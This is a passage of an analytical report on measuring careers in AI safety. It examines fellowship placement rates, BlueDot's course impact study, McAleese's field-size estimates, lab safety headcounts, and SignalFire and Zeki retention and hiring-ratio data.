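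The missing profiles could have a much larger effect. Clay estimated that his 647 people were between a third and a half of all alumni, which implies a total of about 1,300 to 1,900. If he found half of them, the share of all alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing people do, to 90%, if all of them do. If he found a third, the range is 27% to 93%. A commenter pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni when Clay had only 218. The commenter suggested that some people may have left AI safety and not list MATS because the name means little to employers outside the field, while some senior people in the field may have removed it to get fewer unsolicited messages. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely, and this seems right, since it would be odd for someone still in the field to remove a well-known credential. The 80% figure is therefore more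 likely to be too high than too low.

Clay noted with relief that 80% was in line with the rate MATS reports for its own alumni. But about one-third of the people in his dataset are MATS fellows, and he didn't publish a rate for each programme. If 90% of the MATS fellows were in the field, a rate of 75% among everyone else would still produce 80% overall. MATS may also have looked up its alumni in the same public sources, in which case both figures would include the same out-of-date pages. Clay also knew the MATS figure when he wrote up his result, which makes it easier to accept a number that agrees. An independent check would need a separate rate for the 429 people who are not in the MATS row, based on a definition of safety work that the compiler wrote down before looking anyone up.

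The estimate is also a poor measure of how long people stay in the field, because it combines those who finished their fellowship years ago with those who had barely finished. If half the profiles belonged to people less than a year out of their fellowship, and 90% of those people were in the field, the total would reach 80% with only 70% of the older half in the field. People still attending a fellowship would probably raise the rate further. Dated job histories would let Clay or anyone else with access calculate how many people remain in the field after one, two and three years. He listed retention first among the questions he hoped others would answer with the data.

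If more than half of the 80% were at nonprofits, as he found, then more than 40% of everyone in the dataset was. That is some evidence that most newcomers who stay in the field go to independent organisations first. But the dataset covers a particular mix of programmes, and GovAI, ERA, Talos and IAPS all feed into policy, where the obvious employers are think tanks. Nor is every nonprofit an independent safety organisation, since many universities are nonprofits and so are some of the fellowships that employ people temporarily.

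Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. His figures don't include the total share at labs, safety teams included, which could be anywhere between 4.5% and about 45% of the dataset. If he counted the 30 as outside AI safety, as seems likely, they were nearly a quarter of the 130 or so fellows who had left the field. The MATS alumni survey had found just one person in 72 doing capabilities work, but that is a narrower category, since lab staff outside the safety teams also include lawyers and product managers. A LinkedIn search also finds people who would rather not tell their old fellowship where they went, and a survey may miss them.

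### A course with a starting point

BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers far fewer people than Clay's dataset but, unlike it, records where they started. BlueDot runs online courses on AI safety. In 2022 it received 450 applications for its alignment course and offered places to 342 people. Applicants sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience and career plans. From these, BlueDot's staff judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later they searched each person's online profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also surveyed alumni in January 2024. They found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety. That is 36% of 342, though BlueDot gives 37%, which would be right for a group of about 332.

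*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), the version on LessWrong, gives the change from 5% to 37% in its title. The 37% is well below Clay's 80%, but the two lists differ in the way described above. BlueDot started from its own records, so it would normally count a person who had no online presence and ignored the survey as not in the field. If Clay had applied the same rule to all the alumni he estimated to exist, his 80% would have fallen to between 27% and 40%. Late-stage fellowships are also much more selective than BlueDot's course, which accepted three-quarters of its applicants.

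BlueDot offered all 342 people a place, but in 2022 its staff had no reliable record of who attended. Keeping everyone in the denominator is sound practice, as medical researchers do in drug trials, because dropping those who gave up would make the result look better than it was. But BlueDot is wrong to call the 123 "graduates" of the course in its conclusion, since some of them may have accepted a place, attended once and entered the field by another route.

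Subtracting a baseline, the share of participants already in the field before the programme, avoids crediting the programme with their presence there. For BlueDot the difference is modest, with 36% becoming an increase of 31 percentage points. It would probably be larger for the late-stage fellowships. One in eight of Clay's fellows had already done another AI safety fellowship, and others may have come from safety jobs. If 30% of Clay's fellows had been in the field beforehand, the 80% would represent an increase of 50 points.

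BlueDot subtracted 18 from 123 to get 105 new people. This net change equals the number who entered only if all 18 of the original group were still working on AI safety two years later. If three had left, 108 would have entered. The difference is small, but BlueDot went on to divide the 105 into two groups of individuals, and it didn't report whether anyone in the original group had left. A count of leavers, even among only 18 people, would have been rare evidence on how long people stay.

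### The 20 who might not have come

BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had no plans. BlueDot's staff compared the plans these 20 had in January 2022 with what they did next, and read their survey answers. The staff believed that most of the 20 would not have been working on AI safety without the course, but the conclusion applies this to all 20.

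Few programmes make this kind of estimate. This was a serious attempt, and claiming 20 people instead of 105 was restrained. But the judgement is weak. Everyone in the group had applied for a course on AI alignment, which suggests they were already interested, whatever they wrote about careers. The two years included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which many people became interested in AI for reasons unrelated to any course. The people making the judgement had run the course, and they relied partly on alumni's survey answers, as MATS did.

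The estimate could also be too low. BlueDot credited the course with speeding up the careers of the 85 who already had plans, but not with their being in the field at all. Many people with tentative plans never carry them out, so some of the 85 might not have entered the field without the course. The estimate also assumes that applicants' 2022 answers were a good guide to what they would have done without the course, and BlueDot could have tested this. Of the 324 people who were not yet in the field, 105 (32%) were in it two years later, including 20 who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. If about 62 of the 324 had expressed no interest, their entry rate would also be 32%, and stated plans would have predicted nothing. BlueDot didn't publish how many applicants fell into each group.

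The course cost about £150,000, at £440 for each of 342 people. That is roughly £1,400 for each additional person in the field if a funder counts all 105, or £7,500 if the funder counts only the 20.

A comparison group would be a firmer basis than anyone's judgement. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022, and their careers are as visible on LinkedIn as those of the people it accepted. The calculation subtracts whatever change would have happened anyway:

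*effect = (participants' share after − share before) − (comparison group's share after − share before)*

If the share of rejected applicants working on AI safety had risen by 15 points over the same two years, the estimated effect of the course would be 31 minus 15, or 16 points, which is about 54 people. That estimate would still be somewhat too high, because BlueDot presumably rejected the applicants it found least promising, who would have been less likely to enter the field anyway.

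Selective fellowships could reduce this bias by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, which the MATS and ARENA reports do not do. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Two people on either side of the line are often nearly identical on paper, so a difference in their later careers is more plausibly due to the programme. Reliably detecting a 20-point difference, say 60% in the field against 40%, would take about 100 people on each side. An ARENA cohort has about 30 participants, so several programmes would have to pool their applicants. The result would also apply only to borderline candidates, and the programmes may matter more, or less, for their strongest ones.

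### Newer counts

BlueDot now claims on its website that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role there or explain how it measured the figure, so its 2022 analysis remains the better evidence. The claim is also hard to apply to all of BlueDot's more than 10,000 alumni, because a quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people, over twice the 1,100 FTE that one estimate gave for the entire field in 2025. The 25% may describe only recent courses or include jobs that have little to do with AI safety.

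Kairos (2026), which runs the research programme SPAR and supports university student groups, did a search similar to Clay's but started from its own records. An AI agent looked through data on all its past participants for anyone now in a full-time AI safety job. Staff then checked each match by hand, counting only people at organisations they considered committed to the field's aims, and found around 80. Kairos calls this total conservative. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because the manual check should remove most false inclusions but doesn't catch people the agent missed.

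Kairos didn't say how many participants the agent had searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a rate. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, most of whom would have had no time to find a job. Kairos attributed a large fraction of the 80 mainly to its own programmes. Its reasons were that it works with people at an early stage, that many of them had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and that surveys before and after its programmes supported this. The fact that many had been in no other programme is useful evidence against the double counting that Clay's data make likely, but those people might still have found the field through friends, reading or a university course. Clay counted 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS, the joint highest for any pair of programmes in his data.

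Kairos is also building a shared database called Talent Commons, which it was piloting with several training organisations in the United States in 2026. It will hold information on programme participants and job applicants who consent, mainly so that employers can find candidates, though Kairos hopes it will also help track the effects of training programmes. If the database covers both accepted and rejected fellowship applicants, it could supply the comparison group that BlueDot's analysis lacks. People will be able to see their own records and opt out at any time. This is a reasonable protection for personal data, but many of those who have left AI safety may opt out.

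## Estimates of how many people work on AI safety

Placement rates and alumni profiles cover only people whom someone already tracks. They don't measure the size of the field those people are joining, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether a given number of moves matters.

The best-documented estimates for the whole field come from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised these estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE.

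### A list of organisations and a guess for each

McAleese lists organisations in a table with an estimated headcount for each. For the 2022 estimates, he used team pages, LinkedIn, the bylines on published papers and posts, and information from people who worked at the organisations. The technical headcounts added up to 277 and the non-technical ones to 86, and he rounded both up. Eighty of the 277 were in a row called "Other", which covered independent researchers, doctoral students and people on training programmes. He found them by looking up who had written posts on an alignment research forum.

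McAleese also gave each entry a low and a high value, meant to contain the truth 95% of the time. For technical research, the low values add up to 99 and the high values to 558. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide because some overestimates and underestimates will cancel out, and the combined range is roughly 200 to 375. But if he defined safety work too narrowly throughout, every entry would be too low, and the wider range would be more appropriate.

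For the 2025 version, McAleese looked for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. He published no ranges this time. When a reader asked how he had arrived at the headcounts, he said he had looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that each final figure was "an intuitive guess". Such guesses are much more reliable for a nonprofit with six people on its team page than for a company with thousands of employees, only some of whom work on safety. Mistakes in single rows can also affect the total. A reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, and McAleese merged the entries into one row of 30, which cut the technical total by about 3%. The corrected table has 604 technical FTE at organisations still active in 2025.

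### How fast the field has grown

McAleese has only the latest headcount for each organisation, so he has to estimate earlier years to plot growth. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from its founding to its current size, but in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its current size. Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety FTE in the newer table, which implies about 10 in 2015 under the 2022 method and 30 under the 2025 method. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people in total were doing this kind of work then. The 2025 curve shows about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

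Overstating the early years makes growth look slower. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff was 28% a year in 2022 and 21% a year in 2025, and some of the drop probably comes from the change of rule. Under the new rule, no organisation ever changes size, so the total can rise only when a new one starts. The rule gives 386 technical FTE for 2022, instead of the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time. The increase from 386 to 604 is the 243 FTE at organisations that started in 2023 or later, minus 25 FTE at three that closed.

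Growth from 386 to 604 is about 16% a year, and growth from 300 to 600 is about 26% a year. The lower rate leaves out all hiring by existing organisations, such as Anthropic, which had 15 technical safety staff in the 2022 table and 40 in the 2025 table. The higher rate is based on tables with different coverage, because the 2025 table has no "Other" row and so omits most independent researchers. The curves also level off in 2025, which one reader took as a sign that growth was slowing. McAleese replied that it was only September, so organisations that would start later in the year were missing.

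The non-technical figures are harder to compare. Growth from 100 to 500 FTE in three years would be 71% a year, while McAleese reports about 30% a year, based on a straight line fitted to the years since 2010. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field grows, and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

Much of the fivefold increase comes from organisations added to the list. The non-technical total rose by 403 FTE between the two tables, from 86 to 489. Organisations that started in 2023 or later account for 195 of these. Another 128 were at 13 organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier table, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the social effects of AI. The remaining 80 came mostly from higher figures for organisations in both tables, such as the Leverhulme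 Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which went from 4 to 25. A researcher there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks he had in mind, which would reduce the figure to about six. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in some cases. If the organisations that existed in 2022 are assigned their 2025 headcounts for that year, the non-technical field had 294 FTE in 2022 and grew by about 18% a year, much like the technical field.

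### The split between sectors

McAleese groups organisations by research topic, but most are easy to sort by sector. The table below adds up his 2025 headcounts for each sector.

| Sector | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Independent safety organisations | 332 | 316 | 648 | 59% |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 | 17% |
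| Government | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Chinese bodies of unclear status | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1% |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

The non-technical column adds up to 489, not the 500 in McAleese's summary, because four of the organisations he counts there are missing from the published table. Some of them may be frontier labs, since he had promised a commenter that he would add more labs to the non-technical list.

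Independent organisations have many more staff than the other categories, and classifying the borderline cases differently wouldn't change that. Their 648 FTE include 15 at the funder Coefficient Giving and 48 at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or house researchers. Without these four, independent organisations would still have more than half of the total. The government row is probably too low. For example, it has 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute's own recruitment material mentions more than 100.

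The split for 2022 is harder to use. McAleese's earlier table had 55 technical safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and the later one has 85. The estimate for OpenAI fell from 20 to 15, but its 2022 range was 5 to 50, so the drop is not evidence that safety researchers left. The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fell from 25 to 10, a drop of more than half, but one of its researchers told McAleese that the true figure in 2025 was about 18.

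### What the list leaves out

One commenter thought that McAleese had significantly underestimated the size of the field, because his list left out dozens of organisations that do at least some work on AI safety. McAleese replied that he had included the organisations he could find that focus on the safety of highly capable AI or contribute significantly to it. He said he had never come across the ones the commenter named and would work on adding them.

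The researcher from the Berkeley centre objected that McAleese had really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which leaves out the many academics who work on safety at organisations that don't use the label. McAleese agreed. The researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety institutes.

Another reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* tried to estimate the undercount from the revisions to past years. McAleese had raised his figure for the technical field in 2016 from under 50 people to over 100, and his figures for other past years had also gone up. The reader argued that if each new search finds people who had been there for years, the latest total must also be too low, and suggested an undercount of 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the revisions to his longer list of organisations and to the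 new rule for past years. The new rule accounts for a lot of the change in the early years, but the longer list supports the reader's point, as does the non-technical table. Organisations on the 2022 list account for 166 of the 294 non-technical FTE at organisations that existed that year, so the full number was 77% higher. Some of that gap reflects a broader definition of safety work rather than missed people. If technical staff were undercounted by as much as the reader suggested, there would have been about 900 to 1,200 of them in 2025.

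Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni also suggests that McAleese's total is too low. If Clay's 80% rate held for all of the 1,300 to 1,900 alumni he thought existed, 1,040 to 1,520 of them would be working in AI safety. That is roughly as many people as McAleese estimated for the whole field, or more, leaving little or no room for anyone who had never done a fellowship. Clay's 80% is probably too high for the whole group, while McAleese's 2025 tables leave out many of the independent researchers and doctoral students whom Clay would have counted. Clay also counted people, some of whom work on safety only part of the time, whereas McAleese counted full-time equivalents.

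### Safety staff at the labs

McAleese's estimates for the labs are the least reliable in his tables, but they matter most for working out which way researchers are moving. He inferred the size of each lab's safety team from its published research. He estimated that DeepMind's had 30 people, while one reader thought it had more than 40.

A much larger estimate came out in March 2026. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs how many people worked on safety, and when they declined to answer, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. These figures appear in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's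 reprint of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026).

McAleese counted 105 FTE at the first three of these labs, including both kinds of work, and did not list xAI. The six months between the two counts explain some of the difference, but the definitions probably explain more. Glass.ai included people who secure the companies' systems, people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. McAleese counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or on understanding models' inner workings, plus a few governance staff.

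Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the Glass.ai figures were too low, though none offered better ones. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high figure, but its objection is reasonable, since job titles don't show outsiders how engineers divide their time.

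Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the same four labs and Meta. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and put the safety team at under 5% of all staff at one lab, under 3% at two, under 2% at another and under 1% at the last. These limits fit reasonably well with Glass.ai's average of 3.4%. Arb Research also listed 13 safety teams at Anthropic. If McAleese's 40 people were spread across all 13, each team would have about three members, and Glass.ai's 119 would give about nine. Some of the teams, such as trust and safety, are outside McAleese's definition, but 40 still looks low. Meta's account was similar to Anthropic's. It described safety as "integrated into" its work on making models more capable, so it is hard to say what McAleese's five FTE there refer to.

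The number is higher under a still wider definition that includes people who adjust a model after its initial training so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Arb Research treats this as a kind of alignment work and estimated that more than 500 people do it "in some sense". Much of this work also makes chatbots pleasant to use and therefore profitable, and few people who track careers in AI safety would count everyone who does it.

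Replacing McAleese's lab figures with Glass.ai's would raise the estimated size of the field from 1,093 to about 1,360 and the labs' share from 10% to 28%. The 28% is probably too high, because it combines a broad count of lab staff with a narrow count of everyone else. Glass.ai's single count also can't show whether safety teams at the labs are growing. A second search by the same firm a year later, with the same rules, would be better evidence of growth than another estimate made with a different method.

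### The same growth from different flows

Even two exact headcounts would leave most questions about careers unanswered. Suppose McAleese's rounded figures for technical research were exactly right and the field grew steadily from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% a year. The number of people who entered would then be 300 plus the number who left.

The table works this out for two leaving rates, each a share of the people in the field at the start of the year.

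| Year | People at start | People at end | Leavers at 5% | Entrants at 5% | Leavers at 15% | Entrants at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 378 | 15 | 93 | 45 | 123 |
| 2 | 378 | 476 | 19 | 117 | 57 | 155 |
| 3 | 476 | 600 | 24 | 148 | 71 | 195 |
| Total | | | 58 | 358 | 173 | 473 |

The field doubles to the same headcount in both cases, but about 360 people enter in the first and about 470 in the second. If veterans and newcomers leave at the same rate, 257 of the original 300 (86%) are still in the field after three years in the first case, compared with 184 (61%) in the second. A funder who saw the field double might be pleased in both cases, even though the field would have lost nearly three times as many people in the second.

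The starting point is also uncertain. If there were 386 people in 2022, as the newer table implies, and 604 in 2025, about 290 people would have entered at a 5% leaving rate, or about 420 at 15%. The published headcounts are therefore consistent with about 290 to 470 entrants, even assuming a leaving rate between 5% and 15%, an assumption the tables don't support.

Moves between sectors don't change the total, and headcounts for each sector can hide them, as in the invented transition table. The three labs could have grown from 55 to 85 technical safety staff by hiring 30 new graduates and losing no one, or by hiring 70 people from nonprofits while 40 staff left the field.

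## Large datasets on AI staff in general

Commercial data firms and economists track individual careers on a scale nobody has attempted for AI safety. Their data can show who joined or left a frontier lab, which headcounts can't. But none of their datasets separates safety researchers from a company's other staff, or from computer scientists in general.

Safety teams are so small that company-wide retention figures are almost no guide to how many safety staff stay. The Glass.ai search put safety staff at about 3.4% of employees at four labs. Suppose the same share of a lab's hires work on safety. The lab would keep about 80% of all its hires for two years if it lost every safety hire and kept 83% of the others, or if it kept every safety hire and 79% of the others. The larger datasets are therefore useful mainly for a rough guess, which assumes that safety researchers respond to pay, shares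 and rival offers much as their colleagues do.

### How long lab employees stay

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). SignalFire looked only at people who had joined at least two years earlier. Besides the 80% still at Anthropic at the end of their second year, it found 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. A yearly rate is easier to compare with other sources:

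*yearly leaving rate = 1 − √(two-year retention rate)*

If people left at an even pace, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits left each year, 12% of DeepMind's, 18% of OpenAI's and 20% of Meta's.

Journalists described the measure in different ways. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gave 80% as the rate for "employees hired over the last two years", a group that would include recent hires who had barely had time to leave. If a company hires steadily and keeps 80% of its recruits for two full years, about 90% of everyone it hired in those two years will still be there. If only 80% of everyone hired in that period were still there, two-year retention would be about 63%. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) came closer to SignalFire's definition, counting people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still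 at Anthropic two years later.

Those people joined a very young company, since Anthropic was founded in 2021. SignalFire doesn't say how many there were. If there were 200, Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind would amount to four people, too few to support a ranking. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI would amount to 26 people, which is harder to dismiss.

The figures also depend on how each company is defined. SignalFire included only labs with their own LinkedIn page. Meta's AI division had none, so Meta's 64% covers the whole company. DeepMind has a page but belongs to Google, and staff can move between the two. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists internal transfers first among DeepMind's sources of recruits. Someone who moved from DeepMind to another part of Google and updated their profile could appear to have left, which would make DeepMind's retention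 seem lower than it was.

Retention in one team can also be far from the company's average. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and only three still worked at the company by August 2025, Jackson reports. That is 21%, about a third of the company's two-year rate. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, and the 16 who remained in August 2026 are about what the company's ordinary retention would predict. A steady loss of 12% a year would leave 15 or 16 after five years. Nolan, who takes the figure of 13 departures from Zeki Data, presents it as a heavy loss.

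An author list is a better denominator than most in this field because its membership is fixed and public. Doing the same count with the author lists on a lab's main safety papers would take an afternoon and would measure something that none of the large datasets can.

SignalFire has not updated its retention figures. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026), published in June, covers six AI labs but gives only the mix of their staff, such as the 9.2% who work in human resources and recruiting. In January 2026 the firm was still advertising a two-year retention rate of 80% for Anthropic. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by 152% a year since 2022, so most of its technical staff joined after the people counted in that rate. Nobody has published a two-year rate for the later recruits.

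### Moves between labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire didn't publish the number of moves, so the OpenAI ratio could mean 80 moves against ten or eight against one. In the second case, one more move from Anthropic to OpenAI would halve the ratio.

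"More likely" could also refer to either the number of people who moved or the rate per engineer. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, the first reading would mean that each OpenAI engineer was 2.7 times as likely to switch as each Anthropic engineer. The second would mean that 24 people moved to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. The first reading is more likely, because SignalFire partly explains the DeepMind ratio by the lab's "larger, tenured team", and size would matter only in a comparison of raw numbers.

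Zeki's data from a year later fit the same pattern. Of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. The other 40% went elsewhere, including to Microsoft, start-ups, universities, governments and nonprofits. Independent safety organisations probably received far less than that 40%, because several of the best-known leavers founded companies.

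Moves from nonprofits to labs are just as hard to see. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, in that order, and every outside source on its lists for OpenAI and DeepMind is also a company. A nonprofit with 40 staff might not appear in such a ranking even if all of them moved to Anthropic, because Google has far more employees who could move.

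Some of the people counted in these ratios were safety researchers. The best known is Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety (Nolan, 2025). A move like his matters a great deal to the two companies, but a table of moves between types of employer would show him staying in the same category, because both are frontier labs. Even a perfect count of moves between labs would not show whether the independent sector was gaining or losing people.

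### Growth and the ratio of hires to leavers

The Zeki analysis that Nolan describes was compiled from public information in August 2026 and covers 20,900 people at ten companies. It counts research and engineering staff by job title and excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical employees. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3.

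Since growth inflates these ratios, the earlier formula needs rearranging to show what share of staff left:

*leavers ÷ starting staff = growth rate ÷ (arrivals-to-departures ratio − 1)*

For Anthropic, 152% divided by 21 gives a leaving rate of about 7%. If a company growing at 27% a year, Zeki's figure for DeepMind, lost staff at the same rate, it would hire only about 4.7 people for each one who left.

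| Company | Yearly growth since 2022 | Hires per leaver, 2025 | Implied leavers, share of starting staff | Hires per leaver if 7% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 22 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 14 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | Not published | – | 4.7 |

Growth explains only part of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's ratio was 5.7, but it would have been about 14 if OpenAI had lost people at Anthropic's rate. OpenAI's implied leaving rate of 21% is three times Anthropic's.

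However, the growth rates are yearly averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. If Anthropic grew by 100% in 2025, about 5% of its starting staff left, and if it grew by 200%, nearly 10% did. The gap between the two labs is more reliable than either lab's estimated leaving rate, because OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's 7% only if OpenAI's growth in 2025 had fallen to about 34%.

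Using starting staff as the denominator also exaggerates departure rates at fast-growing companies, because some of the leavers joined during the year. A company that hires steadily and grows by 152% has on average 1.76 times its starting staff, so Anthropic's 7% departure rate falls to about 4% of average staff. OpenAI's falls from 21% to 14%. A company growing by 27% with Anthropic's adjusted rate would have a ratio of hires to departures of nearly 7, still less than a third of 22.

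DeepMind's much-quoted fall from 12 hires per leaver in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026 could also reflect slower growth. If 12% of its staff left every year throughout, as SignalFire's retention figure suggests, the fall would mean that growth slowed from about 130% a year to 12%, without staff becoming any more likely to leave. Growth of 130% is hard to believe for a lab that was already large, but Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in April 2023, and Zeki may have counted some of those transfers as hires. If so, the starting ratio was unusually high, and the decline since then is less alarming than it looks.

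One of Zeki's findings about DeepMind appears to be wrong as Nolan reports it. Specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, which Nolan calls a "net loss". But with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. A net loss would require fewer than about 1.2 joiners per leaver. The specialists' share of the staff may be falling while their number rises. The breakdown shows that Zeki can sort people by expertise, so it could presumably add a category for safety.

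Data on start-ups outside AI help test how much hiring affects the ratio of hires to departures. Walker (2025), in *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025*, found that financial technology start-ups hired 4.2 people for each departure in the first half of 2021. By the first half of 2025, start-ups in many industries were losing more people than they hired. Walker attributes this to start-ups hiring far fewer people.

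### Why one source has 22 and another about 2.7

SignalFire published ratios of hires to leavers in August 2025, and its ratio for Anthropic is very different from Zeki's. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (SignalFire, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are growing their engineering teams "2-3x faster than they're losing them". Press reports put Anthropic at about 2.7, within this range, but the text of SignalFire's report gives no exact figure. *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (Semafor, 2025) reports that the ratios cover one year and that Meta gained two engineers for each one it lost.

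For Meta, 2 and 3 are reasonably close. For Anthropic, 2.7 is an eighth of 22, and it doesn't fit SignalFire's own retention figure either. If 11% of Anthropic's engineers left each year, 2.7 hires per leaver would mean that the team grew by less than 20% while the company was hiring rapidly. With Zeki's growth of 152%, the same ratio would mean that leavers equalled 89% of the starting staff. Neither result is believable, so the 2.7 must include something besides ordinary hires and resignations.

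The different dates explain at most part of the gap. SignalFire's ratios cover roughly the year to mid-2025 and Zeki's cover the calendar year, so faster hiring in late 2025 would raise Zeki's ratio, but it is very unlikely to account for an eightfold difference.

Differences in which job titles the datasets count could matter more. SignalFire counts people with standard engineering titles and excludes those with ambiguous ones. Many researchers and engineers at AI labs have the title "member of technical staff", which Zeki counts and SignalFire may not. SignalFire could therefore count an engineer who took that title, or who became a manager, as having left.

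Short-term staff would have a similar effect. Zeki excludes interns, while SignalFire's definition of an engineer doesn't mention them. Anyone who arrives and leaves within the year adds one hire and one leaver, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If SignalFire also recorded 50 people who came and went, or seemed to because they changed title, for every 100 lasting hires, the same adjustment would lower Zeki's ratios from 22 to 2.8 at Anthropic, from 5.7 to 2.2 at OpenAI and from 3 to 1.8 at Meta. All three results are in or near SignalFire's range, so an effect of about this size could explain the whole gap. This calculation is hypothetical, and 50 interns for every 100 lasting hires would be a lot, but labs take on many temporary researchers, and some of Anthropic's 200 or more fellows may list the company as their employer.

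Zeki's ratio could also be too high, because it rests on so few recorded departures that missing a handful would inflate it. Jackson mentions two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their public profiles. If a lab had 220 hires and ten recorded departures, counting five unrecorded ones would cut its ratio from 22 to under 15.

Neither source has published the underlying counts, so outsiders can't settle the question. For length of stay, SignalFire's two-year retention rate is better evidence than either ratio. SignalFire left young AI labs out of its analysis of how many engineers stay for three or four years because they didn't yet have enough history.

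### US payroll records

Economists have better records of moves from universities to companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades, using employers' payroll filings instead of self-written profiles.

The study looked for authors from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic papers, in confidential Census Bureau records. Because many people can share a name, it first found the people who fitted each author's name and location, and the employers that fitted the institution printed on the paper. It then used payroll data to find which of those people had worked for one of those employers. This matched 63% of author-paper pairs. Authors counted as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI and adjacent topics than in any other field.

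The payroll data give each person's employer and earnings every quarter, even if the person stops publishing. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, so tracking careers through the affiliations on papers loses many people when they move.

The share of the AI researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves from universities to industry accelerated around 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Most of the increase came from young researchers who joined companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Those who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The gap was much larger among the best-paid 1%, who in 2021 earned about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in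 universities, in 2015 dollars.

The share of researchers in industry could have risen from 48% to 68% without any professors leaving academia. For example, this would have happened if the number of researchers had tripled and 78% of the newcomers had started in industry. The accelerating rate of moves is more direct evidence of which way researchers are moving. Akcigit and colleagues define that rate as the share of researchers in academia for the previous three quarters who now work outside it. The rate doesn't subtract people who returned to academia.

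The main obstacle for AI safety is that "industry" here covers every employer except universities, colleges and some training schools. A professor who left for METR or a government institute would count as having gone to industry, and a researcher who left METR for Anthropic would not count as having changed sector. The payroll records identify the employer, so an economist with access could probably pick out the nonprofits, although some have too few staff for the Census Bureau to release results about them.

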